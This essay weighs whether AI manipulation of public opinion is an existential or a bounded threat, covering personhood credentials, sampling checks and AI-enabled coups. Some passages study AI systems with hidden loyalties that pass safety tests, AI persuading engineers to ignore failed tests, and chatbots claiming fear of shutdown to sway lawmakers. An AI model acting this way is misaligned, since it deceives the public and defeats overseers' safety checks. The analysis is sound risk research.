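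This limit would have made it much harder to fill Washington's online form with fake opponents of the income tax, or to join a survey panel thousands of times, but it would not have stopped Median Strategies, which made up its results without creating individual fake respondents.

A credential doesn't show who wrote a message. Its owner can paste in a chatbot's text or let an AI agent run the account, and the website will receive the same valid proof. The system still limits each owner to one voice, as intended, but that voice may not be independent. Romania's paid influencers and coordinated volunteers were real people, so they could all have passed the check.

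### The price of proving personhood

Cryptography can hide which person is speaking, but people may still not trust it. A dissident may reasonably fear that the issuer keeps extra records or that police will seize their phone. Limiting people to one account also reduces their privacy, because someone may want to discuss politics and an illness on the same site under different names.

South Korea's experience shows the risks of a state requiring people to prove who they are, rather than only that they are people. From 2007 the country required users of large websites to verify their identities. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the following year, finding no clear evidence that it had meaningfully reduced illegal posts. A well-designed personhood credential would reveal far less about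 its holder, but an institution would still have to decide who qualifies for one.

Some people can't easily meet an institution's requirements for verification. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online lack identification, that biometric checks raise privacy risks, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting people post anonymously after verification and repeating the check periodically to limit hijacking. However, each repeat check could lock out someone with an old phone or no fixed address.

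The issuer could also silence a person almost everywhere by refusing or cancelling their credential, if most forums, surveys and government websites required one from it. Having several issuers limits this power but lets people collect several credentials, so a system can't fully protect people from a single issuer and also limit each person to one credential.

The best-known system for personhood checks is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It uses spherical cameras to photograph people's irises and check that they haven't enrolled before. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data there, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete biometric data it had collected in Kenya. EU governments are due to offer citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. The wallets should let people prove a fact such as their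 age without showing a whole identity document. They could also support personhood checks, but governments would then control who can take part.

### Checks that need no new technology

Officials can avoid many of these problems by choosing whom to ask. An operator can flood an open comment form, but it can't volunteer fake people for a random sample drawn from a list of residents. A city could invite such a sample to a citizens' assembly, where members hear evidence and discuss a question before giving their view. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered abortion before the country's 2018 referendum. Many people decline the invitation, and the organisers' choice of experts can bias the discussion. Assemblies are also slow and expensive, so they suit a few large decisions better than a board's monthly agenda.

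For ordinary comments, an agency can contact a random sample of the senders. If a fraction q of the comments is forged, the chance that n answered calls reveal none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a fifth of the comments were forged, 20 answered calls would have only about a 1% chance of turning up no forgeries. Estimating the forged share to within ten percentage points takes about 96 answers. At the South Coast district's response rate of five in 172, the agency would have to email some 3,300 people, or a sixth of the supposed senders, to get that many. This is feasible for an agency with 17 million residents. The estimate could be biased if people who reply differ from those who don't. Telephone calls would probably get more answers than emails.

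Agencies can also reduce the incentive to fake large numbers of comments by publishing the arguments that influenced a decision and not treating the comment total as a vote. An argument about heating costs is equally sound whether one person or 20,000 people send it. This works less well for elected board members, who have good reason to care how many constituents object.

Publishing polling methods helps in a similar way, but only if someone checks them, as the Wedgewood affair showed. Sites that list polls could require new firms to show individual responses, with personal details removed, to an independent reviewer before publishing their results.

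### Free speech and government power

All of these defences can burden legitimate speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court upheld the right to distribute anonymous political leaflets, in a case about a woman who had campaigned against a school tax. Requiring all online speakers to reveal their names would conflict with this tradition of anonymous political speech and expose whistleblowers to retaliation. Requiring bots to disclose that they are bots burdens human speakers less. But a bot's operator may also be a citizen expressing their own views, so a rule limited to deception is easier to defend than a general ban on automated speech.

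Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for hidden coordination instead of false content, so that nobody has to judge what is true. This is an improvement, but a government that dislikes a protest movement can still call its organisation inauthentic, and the Telegram tests show that the choice of detector can determine which political community gets accused. The EU's disclosure rules also exempt some AI systems that the law authorises for preventing or investigating crime, so the state may use undisclosed bots in cases where others may not.

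The researchers acknowledge that politicians could use badly designed mandates to punish selected platforms. They are most wary of "defensive" AI agents that would answer a campaign with counter-messages, since a government could use these to promote itself. They would allow such agents only with independent oversight, public criteria and clear labels. To make platforms comply, they suggest commercial penalties such as removal from app stores and advertising markets. That could still give a few app store owners and advertising firms great influence over which platforms survive.

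They also propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, civil society groups and international institutions that would collect evidence of campaigns and publish verified reports. It would not punish anyone itself, but regulators could use its findings. In Romania, such a body might have given the court and the public an independent assessment of the TikTok accounts, but it would have needed quick access to the platform's data to do so within days.

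## Is the threat existential or bounded?

Courts, platforms and observatories can limit manipulation only while they are free to act. AI manipulation would be an existential threat if it could end that freedom permanently and in every country. Otherwise the threat is bounded, though it may still be grave.

People who call the threat existential may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that manipulation could cause a permanent catastrophe for humanity. A weaker claim is that it could end democracy in some states. The weakest is that it does serious harm that elections, courts and a free press can contain. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. For example, a state that loses its democracy may not lose it permanently. Spain lost its democracy in the civil war of the 1930s but regained it after Franco died in 1975.

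### What the definitions require

Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could cause the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of a good future. Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this definition in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* but prefers Toby Ord's narrower one, which covers human extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

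Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts some outcomes in which nobody dies as existential catastrophes. Civilisation could survive but be trapped permanently in a terrible form, because nobody can escape it, because a small group enforces it, or because most people want it. The last possibility is the most relevant to opinion manipulation, since a thoroughly manipulated population might sincerely defend the system that manipulates it.

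Both definitions require the loss to be permanent. A dictatorship that ruled a billion people for forty years would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if later generations could recover from it.

Ord also says that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh argues instead that many smaller harms could weaken society until an ordinary shock destroys it. The two views are closer than they look, because any permanent loss has a last moment at which people could still have prevented it, even if nobody notices it at the time.

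### The argument in four premises

The strongest argument that AI manipulation is an existential threat needs four premises:

1. AI makes false agreement and strong persuasion cheap.
2. These can decide collective choices even when rivals are trying to persuade the same people.
3. The damage disables the means of correcting it.
4. The result is lasting and worldwide.

The chance that all four hold is

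P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. Someone who chose 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 would get about 0.00135, or one chance in 740. Those numbers are only an illustration, but they show which disagreements matter. Raising the first from 0.9 to 1 barely changes the result, while raising the third from 0.1 to 0.5 makes it five times as large. Experiments on how well chatbots persuade bear mainly on the first premise, so even very impressive results can't settle whether the threat is existential.

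### Premise 1: false agreement and persuasion are cheap

AI can now write in a thousand voices for almost no money, and chatbots out-argue skilled people in experiments. But even before AI, campaigns spent more on reaching people than on writing messages, and AI does less to reduce the cost of reaching them.

Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, winning over 100,000 voters would cost a campaign $4.8 million to $7.5 million instead of $10 million, which is a useful saving but still a large expense.

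Many people also ignore the message. Tadepalli describes a 2026 campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 texted.

The owner of a popular assistant doesn't have this problem, because it already has an audience. But the eight-week trial of a covertly persuasive chatbot showed that having an audience doesn't guarantee a chance to argue. False agreement requires less attention from people than argument does. A reader can take in a fake view count or a column of similar comments at a glance, and an official may see only the total.

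The premise is therefore true of fake crowds but only partly true of persuasion, at least so far. AI has beaten professionals in persuasion experiments. But in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch's (2026) best guess is that AI falls somewhere between the typical person and the typical professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and starting movements.

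AI could become more persuasive. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI could soon be substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, without anything resembling hypnosis. One reason for doubt, which Linch acknowledges, is that businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. Software companies, whose work AI does well, have adopted it much faster.

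### Premise 2: manipulation decides collective choices

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that researchers and journalists have exaggerated AI's influence on elections. Voters' party loyalties, incomes, friends and experience usually matter more than any message. In one experiment they cite, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

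Simon and Altay also suggest that so many people fear manipulation partly because they tend to think others are much easier to influence than they are themselves. In one survey, 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The same tendency may help explain their concern, since expertise in building AI does not make them experts in how voters decide.

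Tadepalli extends the sceptical case to the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the ads had worked, he reasons, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. It also concerns only advertisements, so it is of little use for judging the effects of AI conversations or fake crowds.

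The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the psychological case against the premise in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. They compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling false news from true. When they go wrong, they are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news.

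The vigilance Mercier describes depends on cues, however, and an operator can forge some of them, such as how many people agree and whether they seem to have reached their views independently. Trust earned on one subject can also carry over to another. An assistant that has been right about tax forms and medicines for years has passed the tests a sensible person would apply, and its owner could use that trust to promote a candidate. Too much doubt can also do harm, because people who dismiss true warnings won't act on them.

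Rival persuaders may not cancel each other out. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest AI swarms could match malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and fear over careful argument, and honest ones can't impersonate people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a side with a weaker case could win because it has more capable AI.

Simon and Altay's evidence concerns national elections, which are among the hardest collective choices to manipulate. Two votes would have been enough to change the South Coast air board's decision, and some ballot measures pass or fail by less than a point. The premise is plausible for close or obscure decisions, but nobody has shown that it holds for a national choice on which most people already have firm views.

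### Premise 3: the damage prevents its own correction

A society corrects manipulation by discovering it and reversing its effects. That takes journalists or researchers who can investigate, and voters, courts or legislators who can act. A manipulator can prevent correction only by defeating all of them or turning enough people against them, as in the scenario that ends in emergency rule.

Manipulating opinion on a large scale is hard in a country with many independent institutions, because it leaves evidence. Velez and colleagues point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that a chatbot can persuade people only through what it tells them. Outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and notice when its answers become more political. The invented polls, the Romanian campaign and the bots on Reddit were all exposed. These cases are less reassuring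 than they seem, because nobody knows how many operations remain hidden.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a deeper reason why correction might fail. It argues that citizens influence governments partly because they vote and, perhaps more importantly, because governments need them. States rely on people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without force. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, so a government that ruined its people would also lose much of its tax base.

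AI could remove this dependence in stages:

- Companies replace workers with AI because competitors who do so have lower costs.
- Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, so the government has less reason to keep citizens content, educated or represented.
- Strikes and refusal to serve lose their force because machines can do the work.
- The companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still.

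No step in this process requires an evil plan or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. People might not resist, because they could become richer while losing influence over what the economy produces and what the government does. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Manipulation plays a part in this account because an AI-driven culture could learn to exploit human weaknesses faster than people learn to resist. Kulveit and colleagues add that a harmful ideology has always needed enough healthy human followers to keep it going, a limit that would disappear if AI systems could spread the ideology themselves. But the main cause of disempowerment in their account is the replacement of human labour. If AI replaces people throughout the economy and the army, they could lose their influence even without being manipulated. Without that replacement,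 a deceived public can still strike, refuse to pay taxes or refuse to fight once it discovers the deception. Their argument therefore supports the third premise only if automation goes very far.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on citizens not using their votes and economic power to keep some control while they still have them.

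### Premise 4: the result is lasting and worldwide

Governments that controlled every newspaper and school have still fallen. Dictators die, their successors quarrel, economies fail and neighbours interfere. A regime that frightens everyone into agreement may also lose track of what its people think, as the Shah's did. And manipulation in one country leaves the rest of the world free.

Kasirzadeh imagines how the harm could spread further. In her scenario, set in 2040, years of deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Mass surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has destroyed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots follow. The cyberattack causes the blackout, but manipulation makes recovery harder, because people who no longer believe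 official information can't agree on how to restore order. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak soon disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but a weaker reason to think survivors could never rebuild, since the disruption from COVID-19 eased.

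Another argument for permanence is that AI could help ideologies keep their followers across generations. Ideologies have always lost followers because children hear other views and parents are imperfect teachers. AI tutors and companions controlled by a state or a sect could pass on its beliefs more exactly. Parents who feared a rival's AI might then restrict their children to approved systems, making each group harder for outsiders to reach.

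Suppose a share r of believers' children keep the belief and nobody outside the group adopts it. If everyone believes at the start, the share of believers after n generations is

rⁿ

Suppose everyone starts out believing an ideology, and r is the share of believers retained from each generation to the next. If r is 0.8, about a third of people still believe after five generations. If r is 0.99, about 95% do, but believers still become a minority after 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years, so very faithful copying is not enough to make an ideology permanent.

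The result changes if the regime also wins back a share c of the non-believers in each generation. Belief then settles at

c / (c + 1 − r)

If an ideology keeps 99% of its followers each generation (r = 0.99) and wins back 20% of dissenters (c = 0.2), its share of the population settles at about 95% and stays there as long as both rates hold. A permanent ideology would therefore need a way to win back dissenters as well as teach children. It would also need protection from wars, splits among its leaders and better ideas from abroad, any of which could change the rates. Nobody has measured how AI affects either rate over a lifetime, let alone several generations.

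### Manipulation as a tool for seizing power

A manipulator might not need to keep the public deceived for long if the deception helped a small group take control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties that pass safety tests and later help with a coup. A few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, planning, hacking and persuasion.

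Persuasion is only one method on that list, and the first makes it partly unnecessary. A leader with an army of obedient machines doesn't have to convince soldiers to fire on a crowd. Manipulation would matter most before the leader had such an army, while the plotters still needed people to cooperate or ignore what was happening.

Persuasion can work by changing what people expect others to do. Linch gives the example of convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. Suppose each of ten generals will join only if he expects at least seven of the other nine to do so. Without that expectation, nobody joins. But if a plotter uses forged messages and cloned voices to convince each general that the other nine have agreed, all ten join, and the false claim becomes true.

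This is manufactured consensus among ten people instead of ten million, and Kuran's reasoning about revolutions applies directly. The deception has to last only until the generals have committed themselves, so it matters little that persuasion fades within months. Generals can protect themselves with old-fashioned defences, such as meeting in person or using codes that a forger doesn't know, and one who telephones a colleague may expose the whole plan. No experiment has tested how well AI could deceive people in such a position, who would be trained, suspicious and aware of the stakes.

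The plotter could also be an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that systems with goals their makers didn't intend could influence important decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit them. Such a system could do more damage by persuading a few engineers to ignore a failed test than by persuading a million voters.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an early, self-described speculative essay, considers a case where the AI has no goals of its own. It quotes the writer Wei Dai, who imagined software that produces the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. People could then hardly join a discussion without risking their values. The danger would come from everyone who uses the tools, even if no one were trying to seize power.

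A successful coup would be evidence that AI can end democracy in a state. The coup would become an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers could hold power indefinitely and control or outlast every rival country.

### Making another danger worse

Manipulation could also be what Ord calls an existential risk factor, something that increases the danger of a permanent catastrophe from other causes. One of his examples is war between great powers. Linch argues that people who believe false things will handle the transition to superhuman AI less well. They might also adopt preferences they would not have reached through better reflection, and then build a worse future around them.

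Suppose a legislature is about to require safety tests for a dangerous AI system. A company floods lawmakers with messages from invented citizens, or its companion chatbots tell users they are afraid of being switched off. The legislature drops the requirement, and the system later causes a disaster. The false majority had to last only a few weeks. It didn't have to be worldwide or take away anyone's power to correct mistakes, because the disaster itself made the mistake permanent. Manipulation therefore doesn't have to satisfy the third and fourth premises by itself on this route.

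Even a small effect on other dangers can matter. If another danger has a 5% chance of ending civilisation and manipulation makes it a tenth more likely, the added risk is half a percentage point, nearly four times the 0.135% in the earlier illustration. These numbers are also invented, but the comparison shows why someone could reject most of the direct argument and still worry about manipulation.

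There are early signs of similar attempts. Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts that the Midas Project found arguing against US export controls and for letting Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Even if they didn't, a legislator could mistake such accounts for public opinion.

The indirect argument can make almost any social problem look existential, since poor schools and bad newspapers also make societies worse at handling danger. AI can also help people understand risks, and chatbots have already talked some people out of conspiracy theories, so the net effect could be positive or negative. The indirect route is the most plausible link between manipulation and a permanent catastrophe, but also the hardest to measure.

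### Where AI companies draw the line

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. Its highest risk level for persuasion was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

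In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its risk framework. The revised framework concentrates on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its other criteria are whether a risk is plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

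This decision gives the sceptics only limited support. It shows that OpenAI thought persuasion was a poor fit for its framework, but not that the company had shown persuasion to be harmless. For example, a stolen election might kill nobody and cause no measurable financial damage. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable is closer to the disagreement, because it resembles the third and fourth premises.

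In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities that its safety framework tracks. The company is concerned about models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI had dropped this risk from its own list, but it signed the code and so took on a duty to assess the risk in Europe.

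These policies mainly cover what a model can do or what customers do with it, so they offer less protection against the company itself. An owner that wants its assistant to favour one side can change or ignore the policy, and outsiders may have no right to inspect the assistant's instructions. The danger depends on what else exists in the country where people use the assistant.

### Two imagined states

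Imagine two countries with equally capable AI. In the first, several owners control the newspapers, broadcasters and AI assistants, and citizens vote every four years. In the second, one owner controls the assistant that nearly everyone uses, and there is no free press.

| Premise | Rival media and regular elections | One assistant owner and no free press |
|---|---|---|
| 1. False agreement and persuasion are cheap | True of fake crowds, partly true of persuasion | True, since the owner already has the audience |
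| 2. They decide collective choices | Sometimes, in close or obscure contests | Often, since nobody with similar reach can reply |
| 3. The damage prevents correction | Fails | Can hold while the owner and the government cooperate |
| 4. The result is lasting and worldwide | Not reached | Fails unless the state can outlast or dominate all others |

Suppose fake accounts and a slanted assistant give one side a one-point win in a referendum in the first country. Newspapers on the losing side have a reason to investigate, and researchers can compare the assistant's answers with those of its competitors. The losers can campaign for repeal, and voters can choose a different government at the next election. Some of the harm may last, for example if voters rejected a pollution rule and people became ill as a result. But the country keeps its means of correction, so the third premise fails.

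It would stop failing if the winners used their victory to close newspapers, merge the assistants under a friendly owner or cancel the next election. The first country would then be turning into the second. A manipulated vote is therefore most dangerous when it gives the winners control over the next one.

People in the second country still notice some lies, because Mercier's vigilance doesn't disappear under a dictatorship. They see empty shops and unpaid wages, and they know when a son hasn't come home from a war. But they can't easily learn how many others have noticed, so each may stay silent, believing that most people are content. The assistant can encourage that belief. It can also record the doubts people confide to it, which gives the government the knowledge of private opinion that past dictators lacked. AI could also let one censor do work that once needed hundreds.

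Most of the reassuring evidence doesn't cover such a country. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic systems, and the field experiments on advertising took place where voters could also hear the other side. The eight-week trial showed that a chatbot has little effect when it waits for a suitable point in the conversation before arguing, but an owner without competitors can have its chatbot argue openly, because users who dislike it have no other chatbot to switch to.

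The first three premises could therefore hold in the second country, and democracy could end there for a long time. The fourth still fails, because other countries have their own media and their own AI, and exiles can report what the assistant conceals. The rulers can also quarrel, lose a war or die without an agreed successor.

The fourth premise holds only if machines replace the workers and soldiers whose refusal could bring the rulers down, and the state has enough power to control or outlast every rival. Manipulation can't create either condition, but it could keep people from acting in time to prevent them.
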